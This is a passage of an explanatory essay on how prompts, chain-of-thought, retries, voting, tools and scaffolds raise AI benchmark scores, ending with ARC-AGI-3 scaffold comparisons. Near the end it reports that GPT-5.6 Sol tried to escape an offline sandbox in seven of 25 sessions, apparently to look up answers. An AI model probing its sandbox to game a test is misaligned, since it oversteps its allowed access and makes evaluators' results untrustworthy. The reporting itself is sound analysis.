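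Wei's defence of exact match applies here too, since someone who needs all 50 steps done is much better off with 61% than with 22%. Google DeepMind's paper adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric underlying such a score only after they have seen the jump. The metric-artifact objection concerns only the cause of the rise, which is just as useful whatever caused it, and just as dangerous if the 50 steps are an attack on a computer network.

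The formula simplifies long tasks, like long answers, by treating every step as equally reliable. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explored a version of this assumption in which an agent's chance of failure is constant for each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then falls exponentially with task length, and an agent should reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

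Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of success against task length can't establish whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, success on the hard ones soon falls to almost nothing as tasks get longer. The remaining successes come from the easy ones, where success declines slowly, so the combined curve looks as if agents became more reliable partway through a task. Zhao proves that the usual curves are also compatible with a rising failure rate.

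Zhao gave two open-weight models tasks whose steps a program could check, and ran each task at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same opening steps when the prompt asked for twice as many steps. The largest part of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the longer prompts. The first step of a 50-step task may therefore be less reliable than the same step on its own, so a tester can't estimate success on the whole task by measuring per-step accuracy on short tasks and raising it to the fiftieth power.

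Sinha and colleagues found that reliability also falls when earlier turns contain errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were affected too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were not. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, a prompt that prevents a few early ones also makes later steps more accurate, and success on the whole task could rise even more steeply than the formula predicts. The figures of 22% and 61% are therefore best read as an illustration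 of the mechanism.

### Techniques that change the structure of a task

In the example of the clearer instructions, the task remained a chain of 50 steps with one chance at each. Other techniques alter the chain. Suppose the model still gets each step right with probability 0.97, but a scaffold now makes it check its work. It notices 80% of its errors and gets one more try when it does. A step then ends up correct with probability

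0.97 + 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.993,

and the whole task succeeds 71% of the time. The weights are the same, and so is the accuracy of the first attempts. Re-scoring those first attempts with a gentler metric would reveal no improvement, because there was none. The gain comes entirely from what the scaffold does after a mistake.

This is a partial reply to the objection. The formula with p = 0.97 leaves out the retry, but if the tester scores each step after the retry, reliability has risen from 0.97 to 0.993, and the all-or-nothing score magnifies that difference as before. The gain also depends on how many of its errors the model notices. If it notices 20%, it succeeds on the whole task 29% of the time. At 40% the success rate is 40%, at 60% it is 53%, and a model that noticed every error would reach 96%. Comparing only "no checking" with "checking" would show a jump from 22% to 71%, but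 a model that gradually got better at spotting its mistakes would also score at the levels in between.

The example also makes two assumptions that favor the scaffold. The first is that the model never mistakes a correct step for a wrong one. If it needlessly redoes one correct step in ten, success drops from 71% to 62%. The second is that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, whereas steps the model has already got wrong are probably harder than average. If only half of the retries work, success is 40% (with no needless retries). When Sinha and colleagues prompted models to recheck their running totals, Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking filled up their context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes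 during the check.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gain from restructuring a task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. When leading models had to write out the whole solution, they almost always failed with more than five or six disks. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, their system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

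Their formula shows why a few votes make so much difference. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the correct answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

GPT-4.1-mini made roughly one error in a thousand moves. With k = 1 (no real vote), a run would contain about 1,000 wrong moves and have effectively no chance of being perfect. With k = 2, the expected number of wrong moves falls to about one, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 35%. With k = 3, those figures are 0.001 and 99.9%. Each increase of one in k divides the expected errors by about a thousand, which is a steady improvement on a logarithmic scale, but the all-or-nothing score rises from near zero to near 100% in two steps. Voting does reduce errors, and the scoring rule makes the improvement look more sudden.

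Voting helps only when the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one, and in the two-answer case it lowers accuracy if p is below one half. It also needs errors that differ from one sample to the next. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 moves, and found none that it got wrong both times. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, majority voting helped only slightly. One likely reason is that those models worked from a growing record of their own earlier answers, including mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi system saw only the current position. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy themselves, so their experiment shows that the system could carry out a plan but gives little evidence about whether it could have devised one.

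Unlike retries or votes, a tool can supply an answer that the model would hardly ever produce by itself. In a mild case, a model multiplies two long numbers correctly 60% of the time by itself and 99.9% of the time with a calculator. There is no chain of steps for the score to magnify, and the probability of a correct answer, which is already a continuous metric, rises by about 40 points. Changing the metric therefore doesn't remove the jump. Plotting accuracy against how often the model uses the calculator might, because a model that uses it on only half of the problems will get about 80% of them right.

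Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that giving the same model a tool can improve its chance of success by an arbitrarily large factor. Their example is a problem that requires the output of a random function, a string of m bits that only the tool can look up. The model can copy the string if it has the tool but otherwise has to guess, which lowers its chance of success by a factor of 2^m, or about 10⁷⁷ for a string of 256 bits. The jump is enormous even in log probability, one of the metrics least prone to exaggerating jumps. The proof shows that such problems exist but not how common they are, and few people need the output of a random function.

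Their argument about token budgets applies more closely to ordinary tasks. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model working in words would have to write out each check, and would run out of tokens long before it finished. So for any fixed budget, some problems are too large for a model that works only in text but easy for one that can run code. The barrier here is partly inference compute, since a bigger budget would let the text-only model solve somewhat larger problems.

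*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) makes this a general distinction. More reasoning helps a system make better use of the information and actions it already has, while new evidence or tools can change what is available to it. Suppose a system has to say whether two coins landed the same way up but can see only one of them. It will be right half the time, however long it thinks. If it sees the second coin, it can be right every time, so one bit of information raises the limit from 50% to 100%. But even this jump depends on what the axis measures. With a blurred picture that identified the second coin correctly three times out of four, the system could reach 75%.

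A search tool may fall on either side of Liu's distinction. It only helps the system use what it has if it sorts through documents already available, but it changes what the system can do if it finds a missing fact. Liu also shows that an upgrade can raise the eventual limit and still lower the score at a given budget, because tasks that took the old system few resources may need more in the new one, so a disappointing first test of a new tool doesn't show that the tool is useless.

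### Three questions about any sudden gain

The clearer instructions, the million-move puzzle and the calculator all raise scores at fixed scale and fall outside the metric-artifact argument as Schaeffer and colleagues made it. But they are very different kinds of gain, and three questions help to tell such gains apart.

To test whether a gain shrinks under a continuous metric, a researcher re-scores the outputs from both setups with a measure that gives partial credit, such as the share of steps done correctly. The gain from the clearer instructions shrinks from 39 points to two, while the calculator's gain stays at 40. The researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results and say whether it applies to first attempts or finished work, since the retry scaffold improves only finished work. A gain that survives re-scoring is not necessarily unique to elicitation, because Du and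 colleagues found bends in ordinary pretraining that also survived continuous metrics. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends comparing results with no worked examples, with a few, and with instructions alone, and treating the choice of prompt as part of what the test measures.

The gain may be gradual along some other variable, such as the number of votes, the share of errors that the model notices, the length of its reasoning, or the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Checking this requires new runs at intermediate settings, which studies that only switch a technique on and off don't provide. If the gain is gradual, testers can in principle predict it by trying small amounts of the technique and extrapolating, but only if they know which variable to change. Testers who had never thought of voting, for example, would not have known to vary the number of votes.

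If a larger model reaches the same score with the old prompt, the technique is a shortcut to a gain that scaling would have delivered anyway. Researchers can then express its value as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match it. A larger model might well do each of the 50 steps with 99% reliability and need no better instructions, but no amount of scale would reveal the hidden coin. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* set out to test the hypothesis that the most capable models show smaller gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier ones, as they should if scale and scaffolding can partly replace each other. But larger models can also benefit more, because some techniques help only once a model is large enough to use them.

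## Prompts for step-by-step reasoning and longer thinking

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out the steps leading to an answer before it gives the answer. It is the best-known technique that helps only once a model is large enough to use it.

### Two ways to ask for steps

In 2022, people usually gave a language model a new task by showing it a few solved examples and then the question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example gives only the answer, 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more, and it wrongly answers 27. When the example also shows the working (two cans of three make six, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes that 23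 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers nine.

The researchers wrote eight worked examples of this kind and put them before each test question. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" after each question raised the accuracy of a model from the GPT-3 family from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples with answers but no working brought the same model to only 33.8% on MultiArith, so the steps mattered more than the examples.

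The method involves slightly more than one added sentence, because it calls the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning, and the second sends it back with a phrase asking for the final answer. The wording of that phrase made little difference on MultiArith, where another version put the baseline at 22.7% instead of 17.7%. It made a large difference on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where thinking step by step raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. Guessing should get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7% probably means that the model often gave no readable yes or no. The 42-point jump therefore came from a formatting failure, although it would look like a new ability to someone who saw only the first pair of numbers.

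The arithmetic gains survive this check, but they also depend on wording. Kojima and colleagues tested 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5%, "The answer is after the proof" gave 45.7%, and "Don't think. Just feel" gave 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. In preliminary experiments by Wei, Wang and colleagues, two co-authors could not write worked examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items. A third wrote examples that let the model do the task perfectly. Without the third co-author, the other two might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

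### Why the steps help

A chain of thought could help because it gives the model more tokens to compute with, may help it retrieve relevant knowledge, and records intermediate results. Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects using the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which used extra tokens but recorded no intermediate results. In another, it gave its answer before its reasoning.

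| Prompt | GSM8K | Tracking a coin through flips |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 49.0% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 50.7% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 50.2% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 99.6% |

The coin task is to determine whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't, so guessing scores 50%. Neither variant helped on either task. The gain appeared only when the model could read its own intermediate results before answering.

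Exact match is a harsh scoring rule, but it probably didn't produce these gains by multiplying small errors over many tokens, because the answer to a word problem is usually a short number. But both research teams always took the model's most probable next token. This choice can flip when two probabilities cross, and accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the correct number was a close second. Near misses are unlikely to explain the gain on the coin task, because a model that was leaning towards the right answer should have scored above 50%.

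However, written reasoning is a chain of steps, and all-or-nothing scoring magnifies small gains in the reliability of each step. Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions and judged 46% of them almost correct, with a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step.

### Large models gained and small ones often lost

In the paper that defined emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues treated prompting strategies as a separate setting in which such abilities appear. The chain-of-thought results show why. These are the MultiArith scores with eight examples in the prompt:

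| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 7.6% | 44.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.2% | 15.8% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 7.3% | 73.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 42.2% | 94.7% |

Without written steps, LaMDA's scores stayed between 5% and 9% from the smallest model, with 420 million parameters, to one more than 300 times larger. With written steps, the largest model solved 45% of the problems, which nobody would have had reason to expect from that flat curve. Wei, Wang and colleagues conclude that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. PaLM's middle-sized model did much better with steps than a model almost nine times its size did without them.

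The paper's results suggest that no single model size marks where gains begin, although it puts the threshold at around 100 billion parameters. On MultiArith, written steps raised PaLM's score at 8 billion parameters, and raised it by 66 points at 62 billion. But on GSM8K, they lowered the score of the 8-billion PaLM model from 4.9% to 4.1%, and that of a 6.7-billion GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%.

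Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, and often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Of 45 errors examined from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, 20 came from misunderstanding the question and 18 from leaving out a step. The largest PaLM model avoided many errors of both kinds.

The metric-artifact argument can explain part of this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that every MultiArith problem takes four steps and a model is equally reliable on each. PaLM's scores with written steps would then imply a reliability of about 63% per step for the small model, 93% for the middle one and 99% for the largest. Between the small and middle models, the final score rises from 16% to 74%, while reliability per step rises only from 63% to 93%. So chain-of-thought prompting may seem to become useful suddenly as models grow partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing.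 The same calculation doesn't explain the gap between the two columns, where the middle model goes from 7% to 74% because it writes the steps down.

The gain also depends on whether the problem has intermediate steps worth writing out. The largest PaLM model scored 94.1% on arithmetic problems that need only one operation, whether or not it wrote out steps. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step prompting lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. The model sometimes reasoned sensibly but then chose several options instead of one.

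### How written steps extend serial computation

Theorists have a more fundamental explanation for some of these gains. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the calculations for different tokens run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one below. The number of layers (the depth) therefore limits how many calculations can build on one another before the model produces its next token. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one.

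A game with five cups and a ball shows the difference. Move A shifts every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going round to first place. Move B swaps the cups in places 1 and 2. The ball starts in place 1, and the moves are A, B, A, A, B, A. A player who writes down the ball's place after each move gets

2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4,

so the ball ends in place 4. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next move. Six hundred moves would take longer, but no single step would be harder.

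A model that has to answer at once must combine all the moves inside its layers. It can use fewer layers by working in parallel, merging neighbouring moves into pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 moves and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of moves, but the number of layers is fixed. The mixed game is hard because the order of the moves matters. A game with only move A would need no such chain, because the player could count the moves and divide by five.

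In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on a task of this kind, combining a sequence of rearrangements of five items. Models that wrote the intermediate arrangements solved it, while those that couldn't mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items.

Written steps also give a model more information during training, since it sees the correct intermediate results as well as the final answer. To control for this, the researchers gave some models the intermediate results as training targets but did not let them write the steps and read them back. These models still scored about 20%, which is chance. On a task like the game with only move A, though, shallow models given the same targets did well on sequences of reasonable length. A scoring rule can't account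 for this difference, because the models should have beaten chance if they had been getting partway to the answer.

### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written tokens. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering. Their central result is

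TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. In the proof, the transformer imitates the machine, using one token per step. Each token records the machine's latest change to its memory, and the transformer looks back through these records to find the current contents of any location.

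| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
| In proportion to log n | Few more, if any |
| In proportion to n | At least every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as the cup game |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

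The second row is surprising because a few extra tokens add almost nothing in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help. The length of the chain has to grow with the length of the problem. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), researchers have since worked out the minimum number of steps transformers need for several natural problems, and have shown that transformers with no limit on steps can simulate any Turing machine.

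Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for school mathematics. A transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's length to evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations in a single pass. If it can write out its working, a transformer of constant size is enough, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations. They describe this as an increase in "effective depth", because the computation passes through the same layers again with each written token.

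Written steps therefore let a model solve problems of these kinds that are too long for any model of the same size to answer directly, whatever its weights. The gain is more than a higher score for a model that was already nearly right. The impossibility results assume that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

The gain comes from additional serial computation, which a model can also get without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that do this by running the same layers repeatedly. For a given number of repetitions, such models can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can, and sometimes more.

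### What they leave open about trained models

The theorems show that for any fixed depth, direct answers fail at some problem length, but they don't specify that length. The problems in the 2022 experiments were probably far too short to reach it. LaMDA's direct answers were no better than guessing on coin problems involving two people, which a network of a few layers could solve and the largest PaLM model did solve without writing any steps. LaMDA's jump from 49% to 99.6% must therefore have a cause other than a hard limit on depth. Training may have taught it to carry out each step but not to combine the steps in a single pass.

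The positive results also show only what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not show that a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively, and they assume slightly non-standard versions of some components. Feng and colleagues tested learning directly. Three-layer models trained on a million worked solutions solved nearly all their test problems, whereas models of up to five layers trained on answers alone mostly scored below 60%. A model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. But each of these models learned one narrow task from complete demonstrations, which is very different from learning a general habit of reasoning from web text.

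The theory also doesn't explain why small models didn't benefit from step-by-step prompts in 2022. If a five-layer network can do arithmetic by writing out its steps, an 8-billion-parameter model has more than enough capacity. The open problems that Feng and colleagues list include the role of model size and how a particular prompt triggers the steps.

### Thinking time as the gradual variable

Unlike a prompt, which is either present or absent, the number of tokens written can take many values, and the cup game suggests how scores would change with it. Suppose that a model can combine up to eight moves in one pass, and count its answer as one of the places it writes down. It then needs to write eight places to follow the ball through 64 moves. With a budget of seven it has to guess, and with eight it is always right, so one extra token raises its score on this problem from 20% to 100%. On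 a test with problems of every length from one to 64 moves, however, the average score rises steadily, even though each problem has a sharp threshold. Ignoring lucky guesses, the model solves an eighth of the problems with a budget of one, half with a budget of four and all of them with a budget of eight.

PaLM's results on GSM8K give three points on such a curve. With no examples in the prompt, Kojima and colleagues report 12.5% accuracy for direct answers, 43.0% for one chain of thought, and 70.1% when the model wrote several chains and its most common answer was used. OpenAI published a fuller curve when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. Accuracy in a mathematics competition rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the compute used while answering. On a logarithmic curve like this, each doubling of thinking time adds a similar number of points until the score nears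 its ceiling.

Making many separate attempts is another way to spend inference compute, and its mathematics is simpler. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that a model solves 2% of the time has an 18% chance of being solved within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 100. Both numbers can be predicted from the 2% success rate, and the model is the same in each case. Pass@k magnifies small successes because only one attempt has to be right, whereas the exact-match score in the metric-artifact argument hides them.

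In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as attempts increased from one to thousands, and that the curves often followed a power law. This is puzzling because the failure rate on any single problem should fall exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster. Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues proposed in 2025 that the power law arises because a test mixes problems of very different difficulty. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the few problems the model hardly ever solves.

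A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the values of p on a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single problem with p = 0.5 would have a failure rate of only 0.2% after nine attempts. More generally, if the number of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(a−1), failures eventually fall in proportion to k^(−a). The shape of the curve depends on how many very hard problems the test contains, and testers can only estimate that from a small number of attempts if they have measured some very low success rates accurately.

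A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt, such as a set of tests for a computer program. On the cup game, a model that guesses at random has an 89% chance of naming the right place at least once in 10 attempts. Ten separate direct answers use more computation than one, but they don't build on one another, and a serial problem needs each step to start from the result of the last.

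### In-context learning and the shrinking value of the prompt

In 2023, Lu and colleagues argued that most reported emergent abilities are really in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. On this view, one general skill at using prompts grows with scale, and the long list of separate abilities reflects the many tasks researchers applied it to. Berti and colleagues include "Emergent abilities are in-context learning" among the definitions in circulation and attribute it to a tacit consensus in the media.

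If Lu and colleagues are right, many of the jumps on charts of model size were partly elicitation gains, because the larger models benefited from the examples in the prompt in a way the smaller ones did not. The success of "Let's think step by step" counts against a narrow version of this view, since that prompt contains no examples. Lu and colleagues argue that instruction tuning lets a model use the same skill without examples, but Kojima and colleagues also found large gains in the original GPT-3, which had not been instruction-tuned. The prompt may have worked by making the model continue the text as a worked solution, a form common in its pretraining data.

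Asking a model to think step by step is now much less useful than it was. Developers train current models by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so these models usually write out a chain of thought without being asked. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that asking such models to think step by step improved accuracy little or not at all, while the answers took longer and cost more. Many models without special reasoning training also wrote out some steps by default, and the request made little difference for them either.

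Models still do better when they reason before answering than when they answer directly, but the default setup now includes the reasoning. A tester can make the gap visible again by turning reasoning off or capping it at a few hundred tokens. Users now have less to gain from the wording of a prompt and more from choosing how long the model may think.

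## Tools and scaffolds around unchanged weights

A model gains little from longer thinking if it loses its conclusions before the next step, and whether it keeps them depends on its scaffold. In 2026, changing the scaffold raised one model's score on a set of games by 60 points. But that year METR also found that two scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models did no better than METR's own simpler scaffolds.

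### The parts of a scaffold

The simplest scaffold in common use is a loop called ReAct. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, then the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds on a public leaderboard in 2026, list many additions that developers make to this loop, from file editors to written guides for particular tasks.

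Tools let a model do things it can't do by writing text alone, such as running a program or opening a web page. They supply exact results and missing facts, and they also let the model store a piece of reasoning for reuse. For example, once a model has written a function that searches for the best sequence of moves, it can run the function thousands of times without thinking through each search in words.

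Context management determines what the model sees at each step. A long task eventually produces more text than fits in the context window. The scaffold can then drop the oldest text (truncation), have the model replace it with a summary (compaction), or store everything elsewhere and fetch passages as needed (retrieval). Truncation is the crudest method because it can discard a rule that the model worked out at the start.

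Memory is information stored outside the context window, usually in notes or files. A scaffold can also keep the private reasoning that a reasoning model writes before each visible reply, by returning it to the model with the next request. If the scaffold discards that reasoning, the model can see its earlier actions but not the reasons for them.

Retries and votes make single steps more reliable, as in the 50-step task and the million-move puzzle.

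Sub-agents are separate calls to a model, each with its own context. One can read a hundred files and return a paragraph, which keeps the main context short. Sub-agents can also take different roles. In METR's Triframe scaffold, an advisor suggests a strategy before every action, several actors propose what to do, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action.

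A supervisor watches the whole run for signs that the agent is stuck. A model that has tried the same failed repair 10 times may well try it again, and the supervisor can tell it to do something else.

Any of these parts can also lower a score. When METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a scaffold whose prompts encourage to-do lists, the model once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

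### Games without instructions

The largest scaffold effects of 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player acts, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 10 members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

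The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let h be the number that a typical successful human took to finish a level, and a the number that the AI took. The AI's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human and zero for not finishing. Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%, and taking 10 times as many earns 1%. Players must complete the levels in order, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and tool calls are free, so a model that writes its own simulation of a game can try out a thousand plans there without losing a point.

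The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. Official scores come from 55 of the private games, known as the semi-private set. The private games are harder, and their rules have little in common with the public games' rules. The official scaffold is deliberately bare. The model gets no tools, only a short prompt saying that it is playing a game and should try to win.

### What the standard setup threw away

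OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, although it had finished commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the scaffold. After every move, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part.

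Under that limit, the model could see at most about the last 42 pictures of the grid, because each takes at least 4,096 characters, one per cell. Even an efficient agent built by NVIDIA (2026) averaged 265 moves per game. So for most of a game, the model had neither its earlier reasoning nor the observations it might have used to reconstruct that reasoning.

OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of truncation. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The 38.3% should be compared with the 13.3%, not the 7.8%, which comes from harder games.

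The comparison is cleaner for GPT-6 Astra because ARC Prize ran both setups itself on the same semi-private games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved | Difference |
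|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 36 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 60 points |

The gap between the two setups is widest at the lowest reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model has to work out much of the game again every turn, so extra reasoning helps a great deal. When its earlier reasoning is preserved, extra reasoning makes almost no difference, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none and its state preserved by the scaffold, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort.

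Astra did better when the scaffold preserved its reasoning, and it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved in both setups. More inference compute therefore can't explain this gain, though it can explain many gains from longer thinking.

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different scaffolds, so the new model doesn't account for the whole difference. News reports often compare the two scores as if it did. TNW made the comparison too, but later pointed out that the scaffolds differed. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement due to the model.

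### Giving Claude Opus 5 a computer

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize tested it only at high effort because time was short. Within a month, the same model had scored nearly perfectly on the public games with each of two scaffolds.

The developer Jeremy Berman built the simpler one. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, he gave Opus 5 Claude Code, a command for making moves, and a log file of what had happened so far. He wrote no game-specific code and didn't suggest that the model build tools. Opus 5 scored 96.2%, completing 24 of the 25 games in a single pass, at a total cost of $540.

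Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totaling close to 12,700 lines of code. For every game, it wrote a program to interpret the screen. It also wrote search functions for 23 of the games and working simulators of nine. It started each game from scratch and discarded its programs when the game ended.

NVIDIA's more elaborate system, AVO, has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With Opus 5 it completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA warns that the difference between 30% and 100% doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the two runs used different reasoning settings and evaluation setups. The runs also used different games.

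| Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Berman's, with a computer | Public | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Berman's, with a computer | Public | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | Public | 100% |

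The table has no row for Opus 5 in the standard setup on the public games. ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because a system's designers may have used those games in their work. If Opus 5 scored higher on the easier public games by the same factor as Sol (13.3/7.8, or about 1.7), its score would have been about 51%. Berman's setup would then have added 45 points instead of the 66 that the headlines implied. The true figure could be well above or below that, since one model's ratio is a poor guide to another's.

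The three Sol results on the public games avoid this problem. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history added 25 points, and Berman's setup scored 35 points higher still. These figures come from two teams using slightly different effort settings, so the split between the two gains is approximate. Sol also tried to break out of Berman's offline sandbox in seven of its 25 sessions, apparently to look for answers online. Opus 5 never tried to. If Sol had succeeded, its score would have measured something other than its skill at the games.

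Giving a model memory and code tools doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which collects mostly self-reported results on the public games, lists a run of the OpenClaw scaffold that had both and scored 5.2%. Another system scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000, while a later one scored 99.0% for $400. Every score above 75% dates from July 2026 or later, except one from a scaffold with extensive human knowledge of the games built in. Newer models may explain much of the difference, but most entries don't list the model used.

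### Gain or removal of a handicap

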